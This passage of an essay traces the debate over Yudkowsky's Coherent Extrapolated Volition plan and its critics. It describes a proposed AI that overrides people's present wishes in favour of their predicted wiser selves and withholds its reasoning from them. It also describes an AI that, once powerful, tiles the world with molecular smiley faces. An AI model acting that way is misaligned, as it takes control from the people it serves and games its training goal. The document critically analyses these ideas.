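By this description, no outsider overrules Fred when the AI refuses him, because the decision belongs to a humanity that includes a wiser Fred. This is true only if the AI predicts correctly. The living Fred can't tell whether the AI has predicted his wiser self accurately, and he can't argue with that wiser self, who may never exist.

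### What the predicted self may not do

Yudkowsky limited the power of people's distant future selves in several ways. As in the cheesecake example, they could say "Wait! Stop!" much more easily than they could give orders. Following an order that nobody alive could understand would mean trusting a complete stranger.

A veto alone could still transform daily life. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to discover which common practices people would later regard as crimes, as they now regard slavery. His possible examples included keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-produced tools. People's later selves could forbid all of these without issuing a single positive command. Yudkowsky also later demoted the rules about influence, so the first procedure might not limit commands in this way at all.

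Yudkowsky also told people not to treat each other as the AI would treat them. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. Yudkowsky argued that humans predict each other badly and that evolution gave them a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". Parents and children are a recognized exception. But he refused to say that someone helps Fred by giving him a genie that explains why his wish will kill him, then grants it because he insists. He saw little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him.

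Both of Yudkowsky's reasons for restraint concern human weaknesses, so a machine that predicted well and had no urge to meddle could put a person's idealized wishes above their present ones, even though a friend shouldn't. The distinction is fair in principle, but human programmers would write the definition of volition, and one who likes to improve other people could build that habit into the definition without noticing.

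The AI's conclusions would have no moral authority. When Philip Sutton asked what happens if someone disagrees with them, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be "under the slightest obligation" to change his opinions. The prediction might be wrong, a different procedure might have given another answer, or his own extrapolated self might be in the minority. The AI might also choose something tolerable across the whole range of predictions, which need not match the best decision of any actual person. Yet in the same reply he called it silly and dangerous to argue with your own extrapolated volition. The two remarks are compatible if your own wiser judgement deserves more respect from you than an AI's rough estimate of everyone's judgement, which deserves none, though you could learn what your wiser judgement is only through that estimate.

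Having no authority doesn't reduce the AI's power. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He wanted it to "shut up and help". So a person might never get the explanation that, by definition, would lead them to accept a short-distance wish. The AI would instead predict that they would have agreed.

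The priority given to idealized wishes was supposed to end as people matured. Yudkowsky thought direct voting works badly because people's decisions don't match their volitions. Once people knew enough and were wise enough, the two would match, and their votes would determine what the AI did. Programmers wouldn't have to set a date for this, because the extrapolation already gives present decisions some weight and would give them more as the gap closed.

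This should work if the AI measures the gap correctly. If it misunderstands what someone would want, their sensible votes will keep looking immature, and firmer disagreement will make them seem less ready. Hibbard preferred a machine that keeps interacting with people to one that computes their volition in advance. Continued interaction would at least give people a chance to correct such an error.

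### The libertarian's objection

Rovner wrote that some of the plan's conclusions made him very uncomfortable, though he couldn't say exactly why. Yudkowsky suggested it was because Rovner believed that certain things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, and the plan seemed to put them to a vote. But an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, because no other record of it exists. If most of extrapolated humanity doesn't share the belief, the majority may win.

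Rovner couldn't see how the last step followed, and he was right to question it. The AI must learn about rights from people, but that doesn't settle who may later abolish them. It could learn from people alive today that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and then treat that rule as permanent. Yudkowsky's real objection was that somebody would have to choose which of people's convictions to make permanent, and he regarded making that choice as taking over the world.

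Yudkowsky asked Rovner whether he would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner answered that the minority should have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that this already requires a system built around individuals. Rovner concluded that he was a pure libertarian and that his worry was coercion. He said he didn't impose his libertarianism on others, since libertarianism is about not imposing. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose it on humankind. When Rovner asked what that could mean, Yudkowsky answered, "Making the choice for libertarianism for humanity." Rovner thought he understood, but still felt uncomfortable.

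Yudkowsky's discomfort seems reasonable. A team that starts with a collective procedure also makes a choice for humanity, one that permits coercion. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design such a procedure. His defense was again that a collective start, unlike an individual one, can be reversed. That will appeal to someone who is unsure about rights, but someone who is sure that nobody may coerce them has no reason to accept temporary coercion just because it might end well.

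Yudkowsky predicted that the majority would eventually side with Rovner on this point. For every inalienable right that people later adopted, he wrote, they would say that the first procedure should never have made it depend on a vote. He can reply that they would know of the right only because of the procedure they were criticizing. Still, he kept a design that he expected wiser people to criticize, because he didn't trust himself to guess which rights they would choose.

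### Should the past have a veto over the future?

Yudkowsky argued against requiring living people to approve the outcome before the AI acts. He compared them to Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Among other objections, he imagined some of them complaining that federal law forced a few people's philosophical opinion, that Black people are people, on states whose white citizens should have voted on it for themselves. If the Americans of 1800 had held a veto, they would have blocked some of the best changes of the next two centuries.

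The example is persuasive partly because its readers already know which side was right. Nuclear weapons would also have horrified a visitor from 1800, with good reason. If people recoil from good and bad futures alike, their horror is weak evidence of which kind they are seeing. That is a reason not to judge a future by the shock it causes, but it doesn't support the view that later generations are wiser.

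Many people alive in 1800 were slaves, and few of them would have needed idealization to want slavery abolished. The objectors who wanted each state's white citizens to vote left the slaves out. Counting everybody's present wishes would have corrected some of that injustice, although the enslaved were a minority and might have lost the vote. So the comparison supports including more people as well as improving the wishes of those already included, but it doesn't show how much moral progress came from each.

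### Where the idealized self gets its direction

The AI finds the person Fred wishes he were by asking Fred, or at least by examining him. It therefore uses Fred's present wishes to identify a self whose wishes may overrule them. Yudkowsky thought this unavoidable and mostly healthy. He argued that someone who says other people are rotten and would want horrible things has imagined an outcome and disliked it, and that the AI should extrapolate the part of the mind that dislikes it. He saw nowhere but human minds for the AI to find a standard by which people are rotten.

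For Fred as Yudkowsky described him, this is a harmless starting point. The AI decides whether to count his wish to kill Steve by consulting another wish he has now, to be free of hatred, which he already ranks higher when he reflects. People ordinarily decide to give up smoking or control their temper in the same way.

Yudkowsky answered the objection of circularity with the same stepwise method he proposed for defining wisdom. The order of evaluation can't be recursive, but it can repeat, so the AI has to start from "the foothills of your current self" and repeat the evaluation until the answers stop changing.

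This removes the circle, but the answers may stop changing in more than one place. Take a man in 1800 who hides a runaway slave out of pity. He believes he is doing wrong and wishes he were firm enough to hand her over. Suppose his sense of duty has a strength of 6 and his pity a strength of 4. Better knowledge would halve his sense of duty, and becoming the person he wishes he were would remove whichever feeling is weaker. If he learns first, his sense of duty falls to 3, which is weaker than his pity, and he ends up glad that he hid her. If he becomes the person he wishes he were first, he loses his pity, and learning then leaves him with a sense of duty of 3 and no pity to oppose it. Both versions of him are stable and content with themselves, but they disagree about whether she should be free.

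The figures are invented, and better knowledge might well revive the man's pity. But neither his present wishes nor the rule against circularity determines the order, so somebody has to choose it. Yudkowsky could treat the disagreement as spread, since he wanted the AI to work out uncertain questions in more than one way and leave options open where the answers differ. Requiring both orders to give the same result would let the AI check whether the programmers' choice mattered. Yudkowsky's sample procedure instead tries another order only if the first fails to produce agreement, so if the first succeeds, nobody learns what result the other would have produced.

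Yudkowsky left a related problem unsolved. The AI predicts what people will value, but its own actions help shape who they become. It might predict that people will be glad to have lost something when they are glad only because the AI took it away, much as the drug would make Fred happy with an empty box. In May 2004 he was still looking for an order of evaluation that would keep this dependence from looping endlessly. That would let the AI finish its calculation, but it would still have to distinguish approval that people reach for themselves from approval it has caused.

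## 2005 to 2014: early critics and Yudkowsky's restatement

Hibbard and Goertzel had argued with Yudkowsky about the 2001 design, and in 2005 they criticized Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Hibbard doubted that people's wishes would agree after extrapolation, and Goertzel wanted living people to stay involved in the decision. Yudkowsky gave his fullest later defense of shared human values in a 2008 series of essays on ethics. By then philosophers had been arguing for more than a decade about whether idealized wishes make sense and why anyone should give them priority.

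### A safe failure doesn't stop anyone else

In his December 2005 critique, Hibbard credited the new plan with dropping undefined terms but found most of his old complaints unanswered. He doubted convergence because a forecast of what humanity would want is a range of possible futures, each with its own probability, and he saw no reason to expect a single collective volition to hold across the whole range. He added that the unsettled laws of physics made convergence even harder to imagine.

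The appeal to physics adds little, since nobody needs a final theory of matter to predict that people will object to torture. The rest of the argument describes what Yudkowsky had called spread, and his plan already had the AI stop safely if there was too much of it. But stopping safely protects people only from that AI. Someone else can still build a superintelligence by another method, and Hibbard pointed out that a team that had stayed out of politics would have done nothing to prevent this. He expected the team to lose if it entered politics at that stage, because voters would be enjoying the benefits of smarter machines.

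Hibbard also doubted that a small institute would succeed before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison. He cited George Davida, an engineering professor in Milwaukee who faced similar government interference after trying to patent an encryption device in 1977. The precedent is mixed, because by Hibbard's own account the government later largely gave up trying to suppress work on cryptography.

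On the correction of mistakes, Hibbard asked what would motivate the machine before it was clever enough to work out anybody's volition. He understood the Institute to answer that the machine wouldn't be a mind and wouldn't need values while it developed. He replied that human brains and evolution both depend heavily on reinforcement, so a machine without it would at best learn much less efficiently. Language models have since learned a great deal from predicting text before any reward training, which weakens this argument. His question about the machine's early motives is still a good one, because a machine with bad motives could do harm before it computed anybody's volition.

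Hibbard also objected to the Institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's main goal would survive every rewrite of its code. He thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem was a serious obstacle, because it shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It need not be an obstacle, since the theorem doesn't imply that this particular statement is one of them. A worse problem seems to be that if the goal is wrong, the proof would guarantee that the AI keeps it.

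Hibbard thought that his own proposal and Yudkowsky's were closer than they looked. All intelligent systems predict, so he saw nothing special about a plan that relies on prediction. His AI would combine everyone's happiness, weighting future happiness heavily and giving unhappiness extra weight. This proposal replaces idealized wishes with later satisfaction, so a drug that makes Fred delighted with an empty box would score well. Hibbard also found it inconsistent that Yudkowsky mocked AIs that confuse smiley faces with people while trusting his own AI to recognize people's screams.

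Yudkowsky replied to part of this in June 2006, in a dispute over another text. Hibbard had said that a superintelligence wouldn't be fooled by tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky answered, much as he had in 2003, that the training would seem to work until the AI had the power to make such faces. The AI wouldn't be making a mistake by its own standards, and by then an enormous number of tiny smiles would outweigh a few frowning programmers. This is a strong answer to Hibbard's proposal, but it doesn't explain how extrapolation would get the right category of "person" either.

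In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer supported the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and called it "a legitimate example of what not to do". He didn't go through the ideas one by one, so the message doesn't show which moral assumptions he had given up.

### Asking again after people have seen the answer

Goertzel's August 2005 post *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* questioned averaging over the ways a person might develop. He supposed that very intelligent minds settle into a few stable outlooks, or attractors. A Last Judge might divide the universe among these outlooks in proportion to how often people would reach each one. Goertzel saw that this division might suit none of the outlooks, or only the judge's own, which could have a weight of 3.2%.

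Goertzel proposed instead repeating the extrapolation in rounds. A machine predicts humanity's volition, and humanity studies the result together. A second machine then extrapolates the wishes of people who have studied the first result, and they study the new result too. Goertzel thought the forecasts could be trusted somewhat if they largely agreed for several rounds. A perfect first machine would make the later rounds unnecessary, but he expected any real one to use many approximations.

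This weakens the priority of idealized wishes, because living people can respond to them before the AI acts. It also lets people help correct the AI. Someone who thinks it has misread their wiser self can object, and the next forecast has to take the objection into account.

Agreement between rounds can still be misleading, because people may change their minds to fit the forecast. Suppose 40% of people support some policy, and would still do so after any amount of honest reflection. A fault makes the machine overestimate current support by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. After each forecast, support moves halfway towards the predicted figure. The forecasts then run 50%, 55%, 60% and so on, until the eleventh and twelfth are both 100%. The figures are invented, but they show how faulty forecasts could lead people to agree with them. One precaution would be to have several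 groups study forecasts from machines with different designs, and to keep the groups apart.

Goertzel thought that accurate extrapolation would be far harder to build than superhuman AI, and said he was offering the proposal mainly for stimulation and amusement.

### Fred and Susie

By 2010 Goertzel wanted to drop most of the idealization. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he rewrote Yudkowsky's murder story about Fred and Steve as a story about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that Fred thinks sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, that he hopes to become a being of pure energy without lust, and that he is really drawn to Susie because she reminds him of his mother. Without that attraction, the idea would disgust him. By the reasoning Yudkowsky applied to the murder, marrying Susie isn't part of Fred's volition.

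The parody works because the reasoning doesn't depend on any harm to Steve. In both stories a hidden motive conflicts with a principle that Fred accepts, and his predicted future self sides with the principle. Yudkowsky could reply that, under his plan, the AI acts on what humanity's volitions agree on, and most people's wiser selves would probably tell it to leave other people's marriages alone. But Fred's marriage would then be safe only because other people's wishes happen to protect it.

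Besides objecting to the interference, Goertzel argued that if Fred comes to see for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way, that discovery is part of being Fred, and an AI that makes it for him takes something away. Goertzel also suspected that a mind with all its inconsistencies removed might no longer feel human.

In Goertzel's own proposal, volition means what a person chooses. He treated each person's goals and beliefs as one set, because the meaning of a goal often depends on beliefs. The AI looks for a new set that best meets four criteria: it is logically consistent, it is compact, it resembles the sets people actually hold, and its beliefs are supported by evidence. The proposal therefore keeps some factual correction, but Goertzel didn't want it to override people's attitudes in every case, because it is hard to predict how someone would react to losing a belief they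 had built their life around.

Aggregation doesn't require convergence, because people's wishes can be averaged even if they never agree. But the result depends on the type of average. Suppose two people in a village of three want to spend none of its budget on a temple, and the third wants to spend 90%. An AI that minimizes the average distance from their wishes would choose 0%. Minimizing the average squared distance gives 30%, and minimizing the largest distance gives 45%. Goertzel listed the type of average among the method's "free parameters". He considered this freedom a feature, but admitted that different groups would argue for different settings. He also suspected that Yudkowsky's plan would have just as many free parameters if somebody wrote it out precisely.

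He also reported a small piece of evidence against improving a mind in steps. In experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program called PLN, he had started with contradictory beliefs and replaced them one at a time with beliefs that fitted the others better. Sometimes the program ended up very far from its original beliefs, even though a consistent set existed close to them. The experiments tested a program's beliefs rather than people's values, but Yudkowsky's stepwise method could go wrong in the same way, with a series of apparent improvements producing a mind very unlike the original.

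Yudkowsky's comparison with the Americans of 1800 is a problem for Goertzel, because an average of the goals people held then would have tolerated slavery. The evidence criterion would have removed some false beliefs about race, but not the slaveholders' interest in unpaid labor. Goertzel accepted that his AI would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side. He expected the average to evolve with humanity, although a powerful AI enforcing the average of 1800 might have slowed that evolution.

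Goertzel later moved from averaging people's views to blending them. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly AI and looked for ways to improve the odds. Goertzel's "coherent blended volition" combines people's views into something new that each of them has to approve. According to a wiki article on *coherent blended volition*, there is "no strong basis" for assuming that extrapolated human values converge. Requiring everyone's approval avoids that assumption and bases the result on people's present wishes. This could work for a committee, but among billions of people someone will always refuse.

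### One human design, with variations

Yudkowsky returned to the evidence for a shared human nature in June 2008, in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. He repeated the evolutionary argument behind the panhuman layer of 2001, with a calculation. Suppose a complex trait needs six genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population. The chance that one person has all six is

0.1⁶ = 0.000001

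or one in a million. Evolution can hardly favor a trait that almost never appears, so Yudkowsky again concluded that complex traits are universal within a species, except where the sexes face opposed pressures. As evidence he mentioned the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, and facial expressions for emotions such as joy and anger, which he said were the same in every known culture.

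One commenter thought this was too strict. If a gene helps only in people who have an earlier gene, and 20% of people have the earlier one, the new gene still gets a fifth of its full advantage, which may be enough for it to spread. Others pointed out that natural selection can preserve several types within a species when each does best while it is rare. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) drew on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who accepted that people haven't had time to evolve new complex machinery but argued that small genetic changes can spread quickly and have large effects. The objection to Yudkowsky doesn't depend on their controversial thesis about differences between populations, because people can share all their machinery and still differ greatly in how strongly they feel sympathy or disgust. In 2001 he had put such differences in the Gaussian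 layer.

Z. M. Davis, another commenter, guessed that Yudkowsky was preparing to argue for a morality shared by all humans. Davis thought this couldn't work because no human could hold a moral view that really was contrary to human nature, so pointing to what everyone has in common can't show that anyone's view is wrong. Yudkowsky replied that the post wasn't groundwork for that argument.

So Yudkowsky used the evolutionary argument more cautiously than in 2001, when he used it to support his definition of Friendliness. Davis's objection leaves him one way to connect shared nature with shared morality. A person's moral view can conflict with other parts of their mind, and if everyone shares those parts, correcting the conflict may bring people's moral views closer together.

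### How Bob can be wrong about his own morality

Yudkowsky took this approach seven weeks later, in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. The philosopher Richard Chappell had objected that Yudkowsky's theory made moral disagreement impossible. If Bob uses "wrong" to mean "forbidden by Bob's morality", and Sally uses it to mean "forbidden by Sally's morality", then they aren't contradicting each other when he calls abortion wrong and she denies it.

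Yudkowsky had asked what "should" means less than two weeks earlier, in *The Meaning of Right*. He now answered Chappell that Bob doesn't have a complete list of his own moral judgements to consult. Bob's morality is more like a short computer program with a very long output. He gave the example of a simple machine with six states that writes about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Someone can hold the whole program in their hand and still be wrong about what it will produce. Bob might be wrong in these ways:

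- He has a false belief about fetuses, for example that they are aware of the outside world.
- Confusion about consciousness has led him to a definition of a person that he would give up if he understood the subject.
- He has rejected his Christian upbringing as a reason for moral beliefs, but without his noticing, it still affects how he weighs the arguments.
- He thinks that God's word determines what is right, and would stop thinking so if he knew more about the universe.

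The 2001 AI was to find similar errors by learning what caused its programmers' beliefs. But now what counts as an error depends largely on Bob's own standards. His upbringing counts as a distortion because he rejects it, whereas in 2001 the AI would have asked what a normative human thought. The last item is different, since a believer would say that knowing more about the universe would confirm his faith. An AI would have to settle that factual question before it could call Bob's view an error.

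When Bob and Sally argue about abortion, each assumes that most people would agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. Yudkowsky thought they should assume this until someone shows otherwise. If they are wrong, each has been using "right" to mean something different, and neither is mistaken about abortion. Agreement after reflection is therefore a working presumption in the 2008 theory, whereas it was a condition to check in the 2004 plan. The presumption applies only to humans. Two AIs, one aiming for paperclips and the other for pencils, have different goals but nothing to disagree about.

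Yudkowsky warned against treating other people like that. He wrote that even a psychopath shares our moral frame if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him. Some commenters thought that plenty of ordinary people would take a pill to get rid of their conscience, and one asked whether such people share the psychopath's frame. By Yudkowsky's test, they seem to. Another commenter asked whether he would tell a gay person that, fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. The test works reasonably well here, because the person's informed refusal settles the matter, but the question shows how easily a difference between people can be treated as a defect to cure.

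Chappell replied that no facts or reasons might ever change Bob's mind. Even then, Chappell could call Bob mistaken, because Chappell believed in standards shared by all fully reasonable agents. He wasn't sure Yudkowsky could do the same, and asked which facts about Bob define Bob's morality. An AI would need a precise answer before it could extrapolate anyone's volition.

### What Yudkowsky thought he had got wrong

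In two essays from September 2008, Yudkowsky looked back at his mistakes before and after the 2001 design. *That Tiny Note of Discord* traces his first doubt to 2000, when he still believed that a superintelligence would find the right thing to do, so nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over who built it. But it occurred to him that people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless. If so, they had a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected that preference. He thought especially of Brian Atkins, who funded the Institute and presumably wanted to live. So he began to plan a fallback morality, which forced him to think technically about how to put any morality into a machine.

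By this account, present wishes came before idealized ones. Atkins's wish to stay alive needed no extrapolation, and it mattered because a collaborator deserved honest treatment. The account also implies that the desire to leave nobody a reason to fight predates the arguments for convergence. *Creating Friendly AI* instead explains Yudkowsky's change of mind by the possibility that even an objective morality might require some starting content. Both reasons may have played a part. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky admitted that he wasn't sure of the order of events, or even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once.

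That essay describes when Yudkowsky finally gave up the old belief, after the 2001 design was finished. In 2002 he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection when he invented, for a science-fiction story, a physical effect that forces a certain outcome. All three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process, and saw that such a process could steer the future anywhere, depending on its goal. His 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. Seeing that the outcome depends on the goal gave him a firmer reason to reject convergence among all possible minds, but it is not evidence for or against convergence among humans.

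### Can one person judge every life?

Well before 2004, philosophers were working on similar theories, called full-information theories, which hold that what is good for you is what you would want if you knew everything relevant. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could have all that knowledge at once. To compare two lives properly, you may have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives feel the way they do only to people who have never known the alternatives. Someone who remembers forty years as a contented atheist, for example, can't know the certainty of a nun who has never doubted her faith as she knows it. An adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but would have to recover all the memories at the end, and it isn't clear that they could then compare the lives reliably.

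Connie Rosati (1995) made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, that people take in information through their own character. What a life of quiet study is like depends on who is living it, so an adviser who appreciated what every life is like would need traits that don't fit together in one person. If somebody became such an adviser, they might have changed so much that you would have little reason to accept their opinion of your life.

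Both arguments concern the priority of idealized wishes. They apply most directly to "knew more", which looks like the safest of Yudkowsky's four improvements. Learning where a diamond is doesn't change Fred much, but learning what every possible life is like could make him a different person.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) applied these objections to the AI plan in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. They replied that the philosophers were trying to say what a person's good consists in, whereas an AI only needs a way to find out about it. It could therefore use several extrapolated versions of a person, each with different knowledge, and let them vote or bargain. They took the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had proposed a similar parliament for people unsure which moral theory is true. This removes the need for one all-knowing self, but somebody still has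 to decide which versions to include. The man in 1800 who hid a runaway slave would have one version who wants her free and another who doesn't, and their votes would tie.

A mistake also does more harm here than in philosophy, where the ideal adviser exists only in theory. Muehlhauser and Helm start from the prospect of a self-improving AI that people couldn't stop, and such an AI would act on what the adviser recommends.

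### Why should the wiser self count?

Even if the AI could perfectly predict what a wiser Fred would want, someone could ask why those wishes should matter. David Enoch put this question to philosophers who say that value depends on what people want, in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Checking a coat's color in daylight makes sense because the coat already has a color and daylight shows it better. Similarly, someone who believes in independent moral facts can trust informed people more because they are better placed to see those facts. But if things are valuable only because people want them, there are no independent facts about value for a wiser person to see more clearly, so preferring that person's wishes looks arbitrary.

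Sobel answered in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information lets people want things as they really are. If you want to drink a glass of bleach because you think it is lemonade, you don't really want what is in the glass. Yudkowsky explains the two boxes in more or less the same way, and the argument works well there. It gives less support to "had grown up farther together", because growing up farther may change what Fred cares about even when he has no false beliefs.

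The 2008 essays give Yudkowsky another answer. If Bob's morality is a program whose output he doesn't know, a wiser Bob could see that output more clearly, even though it depends entirely on Bob. The AI idealizes him to find an answer that his own mind already determines. Enoch's question then becomes Chappell's: which facts about Bob make one way of running the program correct and the others wrong? The man in 1800 could reach either of two opposite conclusions, and calling his morality a program doesn't show which one is its output.

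### Would fully rational people agree?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that people call the same thing good and bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Michael Smith gave a modern reply in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that when we call an act right, we are claiming that everyone would want people to do it in those circumstances if they were fully rational. On this view, present disagreement proves little, because the people who disagree aren't fully rational. Smith was encouraged that moral arguments sometimes bring people to agree, but he accepted that if fully rational people wouldn't agree, nothing would be right in his sense.

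Smith's claim is bolder than Yudkowsky's because it covers all rational agents. It implies that the paperclip AI would have to be irrational in some way, whereas Yudkowsky thought it could reason perfectly well. Sobel also objected, in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), that Smith had given too little reason to expect rational agents to agree. Cases where arguments have produced agreement are also weak evidence for Smith's claim, because the people involved usually shared many values already. They give some support to Yudkowsky's narrower hope about humans, who start with a lot in common.

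### Tarleton and Bostrom

Nick Tarleton (2010) defended the 2004 plan for an academic audience in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*. He accepted that reflective wishes take priority and relied on the machine to get beyond its makers' errors. He argued largely that every particular moral theory faces serious objections, so choosing one permanently would be reckless. This argument is persuasive against hard-coded theories, but it doesn't show that a process of reflection would do better. Tarleton also presented parts of the proposal as underspecified.

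In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated Coherent Extrapolated Volition as one of several options. He called the broader approach indirect normativity, which means giving the AI a way to work out what to value instead of a list of values. Like Yudkowsky, he favored this approach because people have been badly wrong about morality before and probably still are. He also explained that Coherent Extrapolated Volition doesn't need everyone to agree about everything.

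One of Bostrom's alternatives is an AI that does whatever is morally right, using its superior intelligence to find out what that is. This doesn't depend on human agreement, but it brings back much of the young Yudkowsky's hope, except that the builders deliberately give the AI the goal of doing right. If there are no moral facts, the goal is empty, and Bostrom suggested that the AI could fall back on extrapolated volition or shut down. Even if moral facts exist, people may not like them. For example, if morality requires maximizing pleasure, the AI might convert everything, including us, into matter arranged to feel pleasure.

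To leave people more room, Bostrom considered an AI that follows humanity's extrapolated volition but takes only morally permissible actions. This limit could stop the selfish 80% from passing their torture law, which Yudkowsky had refused to rule out with a bill of rights. The programmers wouldn't have to list the forbidden acts, so they couldn't get three rights in ten wrong. But they would have to give the AI a correct idea of what "permissible" means, and hope that the word refers to something. And if morality always demands the single best action, no other action is permissible, so the AI couldn't use humanity's wishes to choose between actions.

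## 2015 to 2026: does reflection bring people together?

Yudkowsky later restated his plan on the explanatory website Arbital, in an article that he and others last updated in August 2023. In 2008 he had presumed that two people arguing about abortion would agree once they had heard the same facts and arguments. On Arbital he thought it unlikely that every human "embodies the same implicit moral questions", so two people might learn everything relevant, reason perfectly, and still want different things.

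Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the theory behind this. It defines "right", for each person, as the fixed result of extrapolating that person's mind as it is now. Yudkowsky compared this result to the number of apples on a table, which doesn't change if you miscount them or take a pill that makes you see seven instead of six. Similarly, a pill that makes you want to murder people wouldn't make murder right, because your word "right" would still refer to what your earlier mind would have concluded. As in the 2008 essays, people can be mistaken about their own morality. But the theory doesn't guarantee that different people's results will match.

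Yudkowsky was more confident that people would agree on something. In 2004, an AI that found no agreement was to conclude that humankind didn't want anything, and stop. On Arbital, the AI lets people choose for themselves where they disagree about matters like pizza toppings. But if it reported that people don't coherently want to avoid being killed by a machine that makes paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect that the programmers had defined "want" badly. This is sensible for such a modest claim, but it makes some minimum of agreement something like a premise again, because finding none is now treated as evidence that the definition is wrong. He also warned against trying a dozen definitions until one passed, since that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

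The list of improvements has also changed. People would know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments at its speed, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The list no longer includes "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky may only have been simplifying, but that was the improvement most likely to create goodwill between hostile groups. Without it, any agreement has to come from facts, arguments and self-knowledge.

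### Agreeing on a method before anyone knows the answer

If people may still disagree after reflection, they need another reason to accept the plan. Yudkowsky imagined two physicists, one who thinks an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another who thinks it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither of them. But they could agree to give the AI good rules of evidence and let it work out the answer. Alice and Bob could accept extrapolation in the same way.

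The two physicists have an advantage over Alice and Bob because the physicists are asking about the same electron. Alice and Bob may have two different answers, and if they do, one of them may lose by agreeing. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people will find it easier to agree before the AI has produced an answer. While nobody knows the result, Alice can't easily persuade Carol and Dennis that only her wishes should count, and including everyone is the obvious compromise.

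A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that there was an obvious answer to whose wishes should count, and how much. Some people might want equal weight for every living person, while others might include everybody who has ever lived, or every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. A rich person might prefer weights based on present influence. The commenter added that equal weights would take much influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Yudkowsky replied that "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary around all the people who are here to object. That makes it a good practical compromise, but people with a lot to lose may still fight it.

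### How one person in a hundred could take the future

Equal weights can also be dangerous. Arbital suggests that extrapolated people could bargain as in a parliament, so that a few with strong feelings could outweigh many who hardly care. A small group of vegans, for example, could protect animals if most people gained little from hurting them. In 2023 Thomas Cederborg pointed out a fault in Bostrom's original version, which gives each member an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail.

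Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everybody else. Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, and an empty future is worth 0. Even if any of the other 99% would use a dictatorship to give everyone Heaven, the average result for an ordinary person if the talks fail is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future is slightly better than one in which the 1% create Hell. So the 1% can demand all the resources in the universe in return for not creating it, and everybody else has reason to accept.

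Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, perhaps including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out the plan. A critic found this fault by reading the proposal. If the programmers had already built in the random dictator, the 1% could have made the same threat when humanity negotiated over how to repair the fault. The programmers could instead start from a rule that nobody may be harmed if the talks fail, but that would be a moral rule of their own, which Yudkowsky had refused to add for Rovner in 2004.

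He did become more willing to let the builders intervene. He again considered a humanity that is mostly selfish after reflection, this time 90% of it, and suggested the following procedure:

- The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated selves may only approve or reject the result for humanity.
- If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
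- The contributors' extrapolated selves vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

Anyone who objects to the filter has to argue that it is unfair to exclude people who would exclude everyone else. The defense is clever, but the contributors still have a veto that nobody else has, so the result depends more on who built the AI. The living contributors don't vote, so idealized wishes still take priority.

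Yudkowsky no longer recommended the plan for anyone's first advanced AI. He thought that even "know more" was hard to define, and that a team was unlikely to get the whole plan right on its first attempt. In his view, the first machine should do a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and everybody might agree to try extrapolated volition afterwards.

### Small differences on a long walk

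Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI with almost the right goals could still produce a worthless future, because a powerful machine would push those goals to extremes where small errors matter enormously. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) applied this argument to humans, asking "Who isn't a paperclipper?" Two people who seem to share values in ordinary life may want very different universes once each has become far more intelligent and powerful.

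This is a problem for anyone who fears AI but trusts human reflection. If slightly different values lead to disaster, other people's values are dangerous too. If human values can differ somewhat and still lead to good futures, perhaps an AI's values can as well. Yudkowsky can answer that two humans differ far less than a human and a machine, and that humans reflect using the same mental machinery. That is plausible, but it depends on how much human differences grow or shrink as people reflect.

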